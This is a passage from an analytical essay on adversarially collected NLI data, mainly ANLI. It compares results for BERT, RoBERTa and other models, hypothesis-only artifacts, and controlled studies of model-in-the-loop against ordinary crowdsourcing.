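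More votes can show that people disagree but not whether any of them made a mistake. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines an annotation error as a label chosen for an invalid reason, such as carelessness or a misread instruction, while legitimate variation comes from real ambiguity or differences in judgement. VariErr NLI, a dataset from 2024, applies this distinction. As *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes, four annotators relabelled 500 MultiNLI items and explained each label, which produced 1,933 explanations. The same four people then judged whether each label and its explanation made sense, making 7,732 judgements in total. According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), they made these judgements two months later, without knowing who had written what. If an annotator no longer accepts their own reason for a label, the label is probably a mistake.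 If the annotators accept good reasons for two different labels, both labels can be valid.

This takes a lot of work for 500 items, and *EVADE* (2025) explores having language models write and check the explanations instead. For ANLI's development and test sets, every writer already explained why the label was right, but the verifiers' reasons are missing. For a pair like Levitt's, we therefore can't tell whether the verifiers overlooked the date or had an argument for neutral.

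## What do models learn from the examples?

BERT and RoBERTa learned a good deal from ANLI, even though some of its labels are wrong. In experiments from 2019 and 2020, Nie and colleagues trained new versions of both models on ordinary NLI data plus a growing number of ANLI rounds. The table gives their accuracy in percent, where guessing would score about 33. The MultiNLI figures are for its matched genres.

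| Model and training data | A1 | A2 | A3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI, MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| the same + A1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
| the same + A1, A2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 90.9 | 86.3 |
| the same + A1, A2, A3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| RoBERTa: SNLI, MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
| the same + FEVER | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
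| the same + FEVER, A1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| the same + FEVER, A1, A2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 92.9 | 91.0 |
| the same + FEVER, A1, A2, A3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |

BERT's accuracy on A1 rose from 0% to 57%, but the 0% is artificial because the A1 test set contains only examples that BERT got wrong. RoBERTa started at 47.6% with the same training data. BERT's rise on A3 from 29% to 46% is more informative, since the annotators in that round were trying to fool RoBERTa.

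Nearly three quarters of BERT's accuracy gain on A3 came in the last step, when A3's own training set was added to the training data. Before that, BERT had trained on the first two rounds but did no better than chance on the third. The new genres in A3 probably made it harder for BERT to apply what it had learned. Training on one round helped more with another when both used Wikipedia text, and adding A2 raised BERT's accuracy on A1 by 13 points.

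RoBERTa's score on A2 fell from 24.2% to 19.3% after it was trained on A1. The A2 writers wrote their examples to fool models with exactly that training, so the test may be unfair to RoBERTa. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, reproduced the final scores by running the released RoBERTa model again, and got 73.5%, 49.3% and 45.5%.

Training on ANLI barely improved accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI. Nie and colleagues reported record scores on both and attributed them to training on ANLI. RoBERTa reached 92.9% on SNLI, where the previous record was 91.6%, and 91.0% on MultiNLI, where the original RoBERTa paper reported 90.2%. But their own RoBERTa had already scored 92.6% and 90.8% without ANLI data, so most of the improvement did not come from ANLI.

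Finding that the new data did no harm was still useful, because training on new data can lower accuracy on older test sets. In an experiment in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023), further training on A1 raised a model's accuracy on that round from 21% to 44% but lowered it from 90% to 82% on SNLI and from 86% to 77% on MultiNLI. Nie and colleagues avoided this forgetting by keeping the older data in the training mixture.

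### Replacing ordinary examples with adversarial ones

Adding ANLI also makes the training set larger, which might improve accuracy regardless of the content. To rule this out, Nie and colleagues replaced part of a reduced sample of SNLI and MultiNLI with the same number of ANLI examples. RoBERTa's accuracy on the development sets rose from 45.1% to 72.6% on A1, from 26.1% to 42.9% on A2 and from 27.1% to 42.0% on A3. It fell from 92.5% to 92.3% on SNLI and rose from 89.8% to 90.3% on MultiNLI's matched genres.

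They repeated the comparison at the full size of SNLI and MultiNLI, replacing about a sixth of the examples. The gains on ANLI were similar in the first two rounds and smaller in the third (A3), and scores on the ordinary sets changed by at most 0.1 points. The amount of training data therefore doesn't explain the gains on ANLI.

Nie and colleagues concluded that adversarial data is more "data-efficient" than ordinary data. This is clearly right for ANLI's own tests. For SNLI and MultiNLI, the experiment lacks a necessary comparison with a model trained on the reduced ordinary data alone. If that model also scored 93% on SNLI, the ANLI examples would have contributed nothing there, and the result would only mean that SNLI and MultiNLI contain more examples than training requires.

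### Which examples do the teaching?

Nie and colleagues also compared training on verified ANLI examples that fooled the model with training on the same number of failed attempts, whose labels nobody had checked. They report that the fooling examples were much more valuable, and that in the later rounds a model trained on the failed attempts did no better than chance.

The low scores from training only on failed attempts have a simpler explanation than bad labels. In a failed attempt, the writer's label matches the target model's prediction, so training only on these examples teaches a new model to copy the target model's answers. The test sets consist of pairs that the target model got wrong. A perfect copy would score 0% on A1 and about 20% on the later rounds, even if every label in the failed attempts were correct.

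Potts counts at most about 14,600 fooling examples in the training sets. If these account for most of the improvement on ANLI, a small number of examples had a large effect. The examples that failed to fool the model may still have been useful for ordinary NLI.

### What carried over to other tests

The ANLI tests resemble the ANLI training data, so a better check is whether the training helped on tests that other people built. Nie and colleagues used the NLI "stress tests" and SNLI-Hard. The stress tests are sets of sentence pairs that researchers constructed by rule, each set aimed at one weakness. SNLI-Hard is the part of SNLI's test set that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. The table compares RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER with RoBERTa trained on the same data plus ANLI. Where a stress test has two versions, the figures are for MultiNLI's matched genres.

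| Test | Without ANLI | With ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1% | 80.6% |
| Antonyms | 81.6% | 85.9% |
| Length | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| Negation | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| Spelling errors | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Word overlap | 67.9% | 67.4% |
| SNLI-Hard | 84.5% | 84.7% |

Only the first two improved noticeably, and both fit the writers' fondness for numbers and opposites. The paper's text also lists negation and word overlap among the tests that ANLI helped with, but these figures do not support that claim. In their conference presentation, Nie and colleagues dropped word overlap from the list but kept negation.

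RoBERTa gained only 0.2 points on SNLI-Hard, which is disappointing because a model that had learned to rely less on stock words should do better on these pairs. All the models were first tuned on each test's development set, which may have evened out some differences, but the result shows no sign of a weaker dependence on artifacts.

Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) later found more encouraging transfer in *Entailed Between the Lines*, a study of entailments that a text implies without stating. For example, if Sophie answers a party invitation with "I am too tired", she implies that she would prefer not to go. They trained the language model T5-XXL on one NLI dataset at a time. The model recognised 71.4% of implied entailments after training on ANLI, compared with 50.0% after SNLI and 52.8% after MultiNLI. ANLI probably contains more implied entailments to learn from, since a classifier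 judged 15.7% of its entailments to be implied, compared with 9.3% in SNLI and 3.7% in MultiNLI.

However, these scores cover only hypotheses that are entailed, so a model could score higher by answering "entailment" more often, without understanding implication any better. The ANLI-trained model also scored highest on plainly stated entailments, which is consistent with either explanation.

### Writers the model had not seen

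RoBERTa trained on all the data scored 53.7% on the full test sets and 49.7% on the examples by "exclusive" writers, whose work is not in the training data. BERT scored 49.3% and 44.2%, and XLNet scored 55.1% and 52.0%. Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible and conclude that the models don't depend too heavily on individual writers' styles.

The gap of three to five points is small, but it isn't noise. Before any training on ANLI, RoBERTa did slightly better on the unseen writers, at 33.7% against 32.8% overall, so their examples were not harder. The gap appeared only as the model trained on the other writers' examples. RoBERTa gained 21 points on the full test sets and 16 on the unseen writers' part, so roughly a quarter of the improvement did not carry over to new writers. Since the full test sets include the unseen writers' examples, the gap between unseen and familiar writers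 must be somewhat larger. Geva and colleagues found a gap of similar size for MultiNLI, so putting a model in the loop did not obviously make the problem of personal style better or worse.

### How much can a model tell from the hypothesis?

Nie and colleagues also trained hypothesis-only versions of RoBERTa. In this table, "all data" means SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and the three ANLI rounds.

| Training data | Input | A1 | A2 | A3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
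|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | Both texts | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |
| All data | Hypothesis only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| SNLI, MultiNLI | Hypothesis only | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| ANLI | Both texts | 71.3 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 83.5 | 86.3 |
| ANLI | Hypothesis only | 51.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 47.0 | 51.9 |

A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scores at or below chance on ANLI's test sets, so the giveaways in the older data do not work there. In that respect, the loop worked as intended. But a hypothesis-only model trained on ANLI scores 51% on A1 and about 42% on the later rounds, so the new hypotheses have artifacts of their own, though weaker ones than SNLI's. Nie and colleagues describe these scores as slightly above chance, which is fair for A3 but understates the A1 score.

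Much of what gives the label away is vocabulary. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple classifier on only the words and pairs of adjacent words in the hypothesis. It scored 54.3% on MultiNLI and between 42% and 43% on the three ANLI rounds, doing as well as hypothesis-only RoBERTa on A2 and A3. When they deleted every noun from the test pairs, RoBERTa kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI but only 24% on ANLI, where the label is much harder to predict from the remaining words.

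The table shows that the premise helped surprisingly little on the later rounds. When trained on all the data, RoBERTa scored only 2.6 points higher on A2 and 1.6 points higher on A3 with the premise than without it. A test set of about 1,000 examples has a sampling error of roughly 3 points either way, so the true differences could be zero.

Nie and colleagues considered two explanations, that the tests were very hard or that the ANLI training data was poor. To check the second, they trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone and tested it on MultiNLI. It scored 86.3%, about the same as BERT after training on all of SNLI and MultiNLI. They concluded that the data was good and the tests were hard.

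The comparison with BERT is lenient, because RoBERTa is the stronger model and scores 90.8% when trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. Still, 86.3% is impressive from about a sixth as many examples, and it is far above the 51.9% achieved with the same data without premises. A model can evidently learn from ANLI how to use a premise. The check doesn't show whether the training sets have enough examples of the kinds that make up the A2 and A3 tests. By Potts's count, A2's training set has at most about 3,100 examples that fooled the classifier.

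RoBERTa was also at a disadvantage when it read the premise, because every test hypothesis in these rounds had fooled a RoBERTa model that read both texts. When trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, RoBERTa scored 22.1% on A3 with the premise and 32.2% without it, so the premise was misleading it. A model that reads both texts has to overcome this disadvantage before it can outscore one that reads only the hypothesis.

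Results from newer models have mostly settled whether the premises contain the information needed to label the examples. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested OLMo 3 32B, an open language model, without training it on any NLI dataset, and corrected its scores for a preference for particular answers. It got 74.0%, 61.1% and 56.8% on the three rounds. The best of their eight language models averaged 78%, though on a smaller sample. These scores are well above any obtained from the hypothesis alone, so the premises contain the information and RoBERTa was failing to use it.

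### What else could explain the gains?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of showing writers a model's predictions. ANLI also differs from SNLI and MultiNLI in its premises, writers, rules and pay. Any of these differences could have contributed to RoBERTa's 27-point improvement on A1 when ANLI data replaced ordinary training data.

The first table gives some indication of how much the Wikipedia text contributed. FEVER is also based on Wikipedia, but its writers were not competing with a model. Adding it raised RoBERTa's accuracy on A1 from 47.6% to 54.0%, about a quarter of the total rise to 73.8%, before the model had seen any adversarial examples. It made hardly any difference on A2 and A3, whose target models had already trained on FEVER. Nie and colleagues cite the data's efficiency as evidence that the incentives worked. If they are right, a bonus for good ordinary examples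 might have achieved some of the same improvement.

Examples can also be useful training data for ANLI even if nobody wrote them to fool a model. For *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) picked out MultiNLI examples on which a model had wavered during training, had GPT-3 write similar ones, and asked workers to label and sometimes revise them. RoBERTa did 9% better on ANLI after training on this dataset than after training on MultiNLI, which is four times as large.

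Training newer language models on more ordinary data can make them worse at difficult examples. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 2.0 Flash on 10,000 SNLI pairs. Its average score on six difficult test sets, including ANLI's three, then fell from 77% to 66%. It still scored 64.1% on A2 and 61.5% on A3, far more than RoBERTa scored when trained on all of ANLI.

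They then tried training GPT-4o-mini on harder SNLI examples. Replacing a small part of the training data with pairs the model was unsure about raised the same average by 1.5 points. Replacing it with pairs the model got wrong did not help, probably because many of the labels were bad. When they inspected 50 of those pairs, they disagreed with the label on 54%, compared with 24% for the uncertain pairs.

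To measure the loop's own effect, researchers need to compare groups of writers who differ only in whether they face a model. Wallace and colleagues gave such groups the same premises. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) assigned workers to the groups at random in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*.

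## How does the method compare with ordinary crowdsourcing?

An ANLI writer's task differs from that of an SNLI or MultiNLI writer in at least five ways.

| | Ordinary crowdsourcing (SNLI, MultiNLI) | Model in the loop (ANLI) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | None while writing | The target model's three probabilities after every try |
| Revision | None required | Up to 5 or 10 tries at the same premise and label |
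| Incentive | Nothing extra for a difficult hypothesis | A bonus for each model error that verifiers confirm |
| Verification | Other workers relabel a small share of the pairs | Two or three workers check every apparent success |
| End of the task | The writer has submitted one hypothesis per label | The model gets a hypothesis wrong, or the tries run out |

Two experiments tried to isolate the effect of having a model in the loop by asking people to write about the same texts with and without one. Their results seem at first to conflict.

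### Twenty rounds on ten premises

Wallace and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had run too few rounds. In each round, writers focus on what the current model does badly, so a few rounds may fix only a few kinds of error. Over many rounds, the model's weak points should change enough that the examples cover most of what the task requires.

Because twenty rounds at ANLI's scale would have been very expensive, Wallace and colleagues used only ten premises and two labels, entailed and not entailed (neutral or contradiction). One group of writers worked without a model, another wrote against a static model, and the third wrote against a dynamic model that the researchers retrained after each round. Each group wrote about 1,100 hypotheses per premise, compared with about 17 in the later rounds of ANLI.

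Experts wrote the test set without seeing a model, so unlike ANLI's test sets, it has no built-in preference for adversarial training data.

For the first four rounds, training on the ordinary hypotheses gave the more accurate model. By the twentieth round, the dynamic group's data produced the best model of the three. It was 84.4% accurate and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on the ordinary data, which implies that the ordinary model was about 79% accurate. A single human worker scored 93.2%, so the dynamic data closed a little over a third of the gap between the ordinary model and a person.

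The dynamic group did so with fewer examples. Based on the shares that survived verification, it contributed about 6,900 hypotheses, compared with about 7,700 from the ordinary group and 7,100 from the static group. Quantity can't explain its lead over the static group, so retraining the target model must have changed what people wrote.

A likely reason is that writers can keep using the same trick against a static model, while retraining forces them to look for another. In the ordinary group, the problem is that workers don't know when forty other people have already written the same obvious sentence about the same paragraph. A retrained model gives writers an indirect signal of this, because it will probably classify the familiar sentence correctly.

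The hypotheses fit this account. Wallace and colleagues found that the dynamic group's examples were harder for models, more varied in vocabulary and sentence structure, and had fewer annotation artifacts than the ordinary ones. This is better evidence of variety than anything in ANLI, because the two groups wrote about the same premises. It also suggests that writers trying to fool a model don't just replace old artifacts with as many new ones.

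The advantage also appeared when the researchers trained ALBERT, a model the writers had never tried to fool. The dynamic data therefore did more than correct the errors of one particular model.

A dynamic example cost roughly twice as much as an ordinary one. The 26% figure comes from comparing equal numbers of hypotheses, so it doesn't account for this difference in price. For the same money, a team could run twenty ordinary rounds or about ten dynamic ones. If dynamic data needs more than four rounds to catch up with the same number of ordinary hypotheses, it will need longer to catch up on an equal budget.

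The dynamic data brought no gain on MultiNLI or HANS, both of which use other premises. HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shallow cues, such as assuming that a hypothesis made of the premise's words must be true. The models had apparently learned more about what follows from the ten paragraphs used as premises, but there is no sign that they had become better at inference in general.

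### A randomised trial in question answering

Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned workers to groups, so a difference in the results is unlikely to come from one group having better writers. The task was question answering. A worker read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions, and highlighted each answer in the passage. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and a third saw no model. All three groups used the same pool of passages.

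Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions. Writers facing a model received another $0.15 for each question the model got wrong, so five successes doubled their pay. The model's answer counted as wrong if its word overlap with the highlighted answer, measured by F1, was below 40%. The study involved 984 workers, 741 of whom wrote questions. It took seven months, cost about $50,000, and produced around 50,000 questions per group.

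The researchers then counted how many of the five questions written to fool BERT about each passage had succeeded. If two had, they put those two in one dataset, two picked at random from the same five in a second, and two random ordinary questions about the passage in a third. The three datasets therefore had the same passages, the same number of questions per passage, and 11,330 training questions each. The researchers repeated the procedure for ELECTRA, with 14,556 training questions per dataset. This step is the most useful part of the design because it separates trying to fool a model from succeeding, which ANLI combines.

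The table shows how well models performed after training on each of the three BERT datasets. The scores are exact match, the percentage of questions for which the model gives exactly the highlighted answer. They are averaged here from the published results. The three adversarial tests come from an earlier project in which people wrote questions to fool three different models. The twelve other tests are a standard collection covering news, biomedicine, trivia, school textbooks and other material.

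| Model | Tests | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the BERT group | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Three adversarial | 16.9 | 19.5 | 17.7 |
| BERT | Twelve other | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa | Three adversarial | 32.8 | 33.5 | 24.3 |
| RoBERTa | Twelve other | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA | Three adversarial | 20.6 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| ELECTRA | Twelve other | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

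On the twelve other tests, ordinary questions were the best training data for all three models. RoBERTa scored higher on eleven of the twelve after training on ordinary questions than after training on questions that had fooled BERT. The exception was DROP, where it scored 24.4 with the ordinary questions and 34.1 with the fooling ones. DROP requires a lot of numerical reasoning. It is also arguably a fourth adversarial test, because its creators too accepted only questions that a model got wrong.

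Kaushik and colleagues concluded that adversarial training data usually helps on adversarial tests, but the averages suggest that this is mostly true of RoBERTa. BERT did slightly worse on those tests after training on the questions that had fooled it than after training on ordinary ones, and ELECTRA did equally well with either. BERT benefited when the researchers added the 23,100 older questions they had used to train the target models. It then averaged 22.7 on the adversarial tests with the questions that had fooled it and 19.1 with the ordinary ones.

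The middle column is surprising because, in every row, a random sample of the examples people wrote while trying to fool BERT was better training data than a sample of only the examples that succeeded. For RoBERTa on the twelve other tests, writing with a model in the loop lowered the score by 1.3 points compared with ordinary writing, and keeping only the successes lowered it by another 4.6, so most of the loss came from the selection.

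The fooling questions still lowered RoBERTa's scores when they were mixed with the older questions. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on the twelve tests after training on the older questions alone. Adding ordinary questions raised the average to 47.7, and adding random ones from the BERT group raised it to 47.0, but adding the fooling questions lowered it to 42.2.

One reason may be that the successes cover a narrower range of questions. Of the 1,130 questions in each development set, 148 begin with "when" in the ordinary set, 103 in the random sample from the BERT group, and only 50 in the set that fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues think that BERT was good at dates and that the writers noticed and asked about other things. A model trained only on the successes therefore has few examples about dates to learn from, although many ordinary questions are about them.

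Wrong answers are another possible reason, since they are concentrated among the questions that appear to fool the model, as writers' mistakes were in ANLI before verification. Validators checked only about 20% of the questions, and the researchers discarded a worker's questions if at least a fifth of those checked were bad. Judging by the dataset sizes, about 27% of the BERT group's questions fooled the model. If 5% of all questions had a wrong answer highlighted, these could make up over 18% of the successes.

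### Do the two experiments disagree?

The two studies mostly agree where they overlap. In their question-answering trial, Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round against fixed models and found ordinary data better on most tests. Wallace and colleagues also found ordinary data better after one round, and after four. On datasets from other projects, models trained on their final dynamic data had no advantage. The studies conflict only over the later rounds and the experts' test set, and the question-answering trial had no equivalent of either.

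The number of rounds is therefore the obvious explanation, and the mechanism is plausible. If a model has trained on few questions about dates, writers in a second round would discover that such questions fool it and write more of them, filling the gap left by the first round. A single round offers no chance to correct gaps in this way. Kiela and colleagues describe how the process can fail when writers concentrate on one weakness while the model forgets what it learned earlier, so that progress goes in circles. Their remedy is to keep the data from previous rounds.

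*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) gives a reason to be cautious about adding rounds. It analyses a process that alternates between collecting data and building a classifier. If each classifier still gets a share ε of its round's data wrong, the process isn't guaranteed to bring the overall error below the order of ε², and rounds after the third have no provable benefit. When some labels are wrong, the later rounds concentrate on the mislabelled examples. This doesn't contradict the twenty-round experiment, since a method can work well without a guarantee, and verifiers checked every hypothesis there. But the dynamic group took the lead only after the fourth round, when further rounds no longer have a provable benefit.

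The two studies also differ in how many examples they collected per text. The BERT datasets average about three training questions per passage, across 3,412 passages. The NLI experiment had hundreds of verified hypotheses per premise. By the twentieth round, the ordinary writers had probably run out of obvious things to say about ten paragraphs, and more hypotheses like the ones they had already written would teach a model little. With a new premise for every few hypotheses, ordinary writers might never run out. If so, the dynamic group won because there were few premises, and twenty rounds at ANLI's scale might not produce the same result. Neither experiment varied the number of premises, so this is a guess.

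The choice of test may also matter. Experts who are testing how well a model understands a paragraph are likely to ask about details that ordinary workers skip, and the dynamic group had to look for such details too. A test made of typical crowdsourced hypotheses could have favoured the ordinary data. Checking this would be fairly easy, because it requires only a new test set for the same ten premises.

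Finally, an NLI writer can reverse the label by changing one word, whereas a question writer needs an answer that appears in the passage. I see no strong reason for this to reverse the result, and the difference in verification seems more important.

Someone could test that directly by having verifiers check all the questions that fooled BERT and then training on the ones that pass. Wrong labels are also probably why Stacey and colleagues could not improve GPT-4o-mini with SNLI pairs it had got wrong.

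*Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to learn which failures are worth training on. A language model writes the hypotheses, and the system keeps those that the target model gets wrong if three judge models all agree with the intended label. It then groups similar failures into clusters, and a small neural network chooses which clusters to use. The network's reward rises if the retrained target model improves on validation data, and falls if that model does worse on what it had already learned or if retraining takes a lot of new data.

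Kazoom and colleagues report that their method worked better than a fixed rule for selecting failures or synthetic data that targets no particular weakness. RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of the model used for ANLI, rose from 88.5% to 92.6% on SNLI, from 75.0% to 81.0% on ANLI and from 54.7% to 72.0% on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI gain is weak evidence about how the method compares with ordinary data, because 54.7% is a very low starting point. RoBERTa-Large scored about 91% on MultiNLI in 2019 after ordinary training. The experiment also had no human writers, but it does support the idea that a model learns much more from some failures than from others.

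### Changing the writing task instead

A target model is not the only way to stop people from writing the first sentence that comes to mind. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, compared the MultiNLI procedure with four alternatives. Professional annotators wrote 8,500 training examples under each, using premises from Wikipedia:

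- In the paragraph version, the premise was a whole paragraph instead of a sentence.
- In the first editing version, each text box already contained a copy of the premise, and annotators changed it to fit the label. One of them turned a claim that a standpoint would "promote" Deaf people's rights into one that it would "demote" them.
- In the second editing version, the boxes contained a different sentence that resembled the premise.
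- In the contrast version, annotators saw two similar premises and had to write one sentence that was true only of the first and another that was false only of the first. This produced no neutral examples.

The researchers wanted training data that would help with other language tasks. They trained RoBERTa and XLNet on each dataset, then trained them further on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and averaged the scores.

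| Training data | Hypothesis-only accuracy | SuperGLUE, RoBERTa | SuperGLUE, XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No NLI data | – | 67.3 | 62.7 |
| MultiNLI procedure | 57.9% | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| Paragraph | 48.3% | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| Editing the premise | 40.4% | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| Editing a similar sentence | 45.1% | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| Contrast (two labels) | 56.9% | 69.2 | 66.3 |

The first three alternatives clearly reduced artifacts. The contrast version has only two labels, so its 56.9% is best compared with the 62.4% for a two-label sample of MultiNLI. Under the MultiNLI procedure, 231 of the 255 hypotheses containing "never" were contradictions. Editing the premise largely removed this link between negation and contradiction, and no equally strong cue to the label replaced it.

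But data from all four alternatives prepared models less well for other tasks than data from the ordinary procedure did, so fewer artifacts don't guarantee better training data. The result is more convincing because the order of the experiments should have put the ordinary procedure at a slight disadvantage. Many annotators worked under several protocols in turn and had received more feedback by the time they reached the later ones. Bowman and colleagues suggest that an empty text box encourages useful creativity and that artifacts are a tolerable side effect.

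The editing protocols were no faster than the others. Annotators took three to four minutes per prompt under every protocol, including the one that had them read whole paragraphs.

Using a paragraph instead of a sentence as the premise lowered hypothesis-only accuracy by almost ten points, without any model in the loop. ANLI's premises are also long, which may partly explain why its artifacts are weaker.

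Bowman and colleagues also included ANLI in their comparison. After training on 8,500 MultiNLI examples, RoBERTa averaged 71.0 on SuperGLUE and XLNet averaged 67.6. With 8,500 ANLI examples, they averaged 70.5 and 67.2. This surprised Bowman and colleagues because the full ANLI training set had done better than the full MultiNLI set. However, their "ANLI" combined SNLI, MultiNLI and the new adversarial rounds, about 1.1 million examples. The adversarial rounds make up about 15% of that, so a random sample of 8,500 would contain some 1,250 examples from them, of which only about a hundred had fooled a model. Half of the sample would come from SNLI. The small difference is more likely to reflect the simplicity of SNLI's captions than any effect of adversarial writing.

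### A linguist who advises the writers

Parrish and colleagues replaced the target model with linguists who could explain what was wrong with the data. Three groups of about 30 to 37 crowdworkers each produced 3,500 examples a week for five weekly rounds. The first group followed the MultiNLI procedure. The second received a new list of banned words each round, five to seven for every label, and an optional challenge with a bonus of $0.05 to $0.10. The third had the same rules as the second and could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

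One challenge was to use none of the premise's content words. For a premise about a woman who "doesn't floss while driving", one worker wrote the neutral hypothesis "The woman has an automated car." Another challenge was to take a word that the linguists had banned for one label and use it under a different one, which directly aimed to make the word a less reliable clue to the label. Workers attempted the challenges in 29% of examples in the second group and 21% in the third. In an exit survey, more than half said they would have done more for better pay.

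The rules helped with the problems they addressed. By the last round, a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI was 87% accurate on the ordinary group's examples, 82% on the second group's and 84% on the third's. As the training sets grew, hypothesis-only accuracy rose in all three groups, but less in the two with linguists. After the challenges about word overlap, models trained on data from those two groups also did better on parts of HANS, although the improvement was statistically significant only for models that had already trained on MultiNLI.

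None of this carried over to MultiNLI or ANLI, where the three groups' data gave about the same accuracy. Similarly, the twenty-round experiment had produced data that was better by several measures but gave no benefit on other people's datasets.

Adding linguists to ordinary crowdsourcing probably costs less than using a dynamic target model, at least at this scale. Parrish and colleagues valued the experts' time at $40 an hour and estimated a cost per example of about $0.38 for the ordinary group, $0.50 with linguists and $0.60 with the chatroom. The last two are 31% and 59% more than the first, while dynamic adversarial collection costs roughly 100% more. The chatroom nearly doubled the experts' hours and had no measurable effect on the data, though the workers liked it.

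### A game between people

A contest between humans can also replace the bonus for fooling a model. For *Fool Me Twice*, Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues (2021) built an online game for Google employees. A player receives a Wikipedia page, writes a true or false claim about it, and marks the sentences that prove or refute the claim. Other players then see two claims and have to pick the false one.

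A correct answer is worth up to 120 points, but the value falls over time and each time the player asks for evidence. The points that the player loses go to the claim's author. For example, if a player finds the false claim with 70 points left, the author gets the other 50. If the player picks the wrong claim, neither the player nor the author gets any points.

This last rule replaces some of the verification. An author who labels a false claim as true will mislead the other players and so will usually earn nothing. Authors do best with claims that people find difficult but still get right. ANLI's writers, by contrast, had no reason to care whether their hypotheses were difficult for people, as long as the verifiers agreed with the label.

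The game does give authors some machine feedback. As they write, they see which evidence a simple search program would find for their claim, with the words that helped it highlighted. This encourages them to avoid the page's own vocabulary, much as the target model's probabilities did in ANLI. One author wrote that Charles Evans Hughes "shuffled off this mortal coil in Massachusetts", a rewording similar to the one about the assassin who "laid waste to" a journalist.

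The players produced 12,968 claims, about half of them true. A BERT model given only the claim was 61.9% accurate, compared with 79.1% on FEVER, whose crowdworkers had written claims such as "Toy Story is incapable of being a film." When BERT was also given the evidence, it scored 78.1% on the game's claims and 93.3% on FEVER's. So the game reduced artifacts and made the task harder without showing anyone a classifier's prediction. This comparison is less controlled than the others because the Google employees who played differed from FEVER's crowdworkers in more than the rules they followed. Each model was also trained and tested on the same dataset, so it is unclear whether the game's claims are better training data for anything else.

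Eisenschlos and colleagues also read 50 claims that both the players and the models had got wrong, where labeling errors should be most common. Only two had the wrong label, and two more lacked necessary evidence. About a quarter of the 50 depended on the order or timing of events, and another quarter on other reasoning, such as working out that the child of two cousins is also their second cousin. Paraphrase accounted for 22%. In another 16%, the author had worded the claim to lead readers to a related passage that did not settle the question, which isn't possible in ANLI because readers are given a single premise.

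## Can examples written against one model test other models fairly?

An adversarial test set is unfair to its target model because researchers build it from that model's mistakes. BERT scored 0% on A1 for this reason, and few people would take that score as a measure of its ability. Comparisons between the target and other models can mislead more easily. In the 2020 results from Nie and colleagues, a BERT model trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and A1 scored 32.6% on A2, while a RoBERTa model, the kind A2 was written to fool, scored 19.3% after training on the same data plus FEVER. On MultiNLI, the same two models scored 86.3% and 90.9%. A team that used A2 to choose between them would have picked BERT, the weaker model, though its 32.6% is no better than guessing.

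The bias favours RoBERTa on A1. When both models had trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, RoBERTa led BERT by 47.6 points there, but the scores don't show how much of that lead came from the selection.

### What drawing from several target models changes

In the second and third rounds, the program picked one of several RoBERTa models to judge each attempt. Suppose there were *K* models and each one's mistakes supplied an equal share of the test set. A given model scores zero on its own share, so its overall score is

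score = (1 − 1/K) × s,

where *s* is how often it is right about examples that fooled one of the other models. Nie and colleagues don't give *K*. If it was 5, the 19.3% on A2 implies that *s* was about 24%, and the 20.4% on A3 implies about 26%. Chance is 33%, so these models did badly even on examples that had fooled a different copy. Nie and colleagues concluded that the workers had found weaknesses of this class of model, not of a single copy. The conclusion holds for any *K* of three or more. With only two models, *s* would be about 40%, which is above chance.

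Using more copies therefore removes only part of the disadvantage. A RoBERTa model trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI was not a target in any round, yet it scored just 25.4% on A2 and 22.1% on A3. It had the same pre-training as the targets and apparently shares many of their weaknesses.

Training on ANLI reduces the target model's handicap but may not remove it. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa and XLNet, which was never a target, on all the available data. RoBERTa did better on SNLI, MultiNLI and A1 (73.8% against 67.6% on A1). XLNet did better only on A2 (50.7% against 48.9%) and A3 (48.3% against 44.4%), the two rounds that people had written against RoBERTa. The A2 difference could easily be chance, and the A3 difference is of borderline statistical significance.

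### Eighteen models on ANLI

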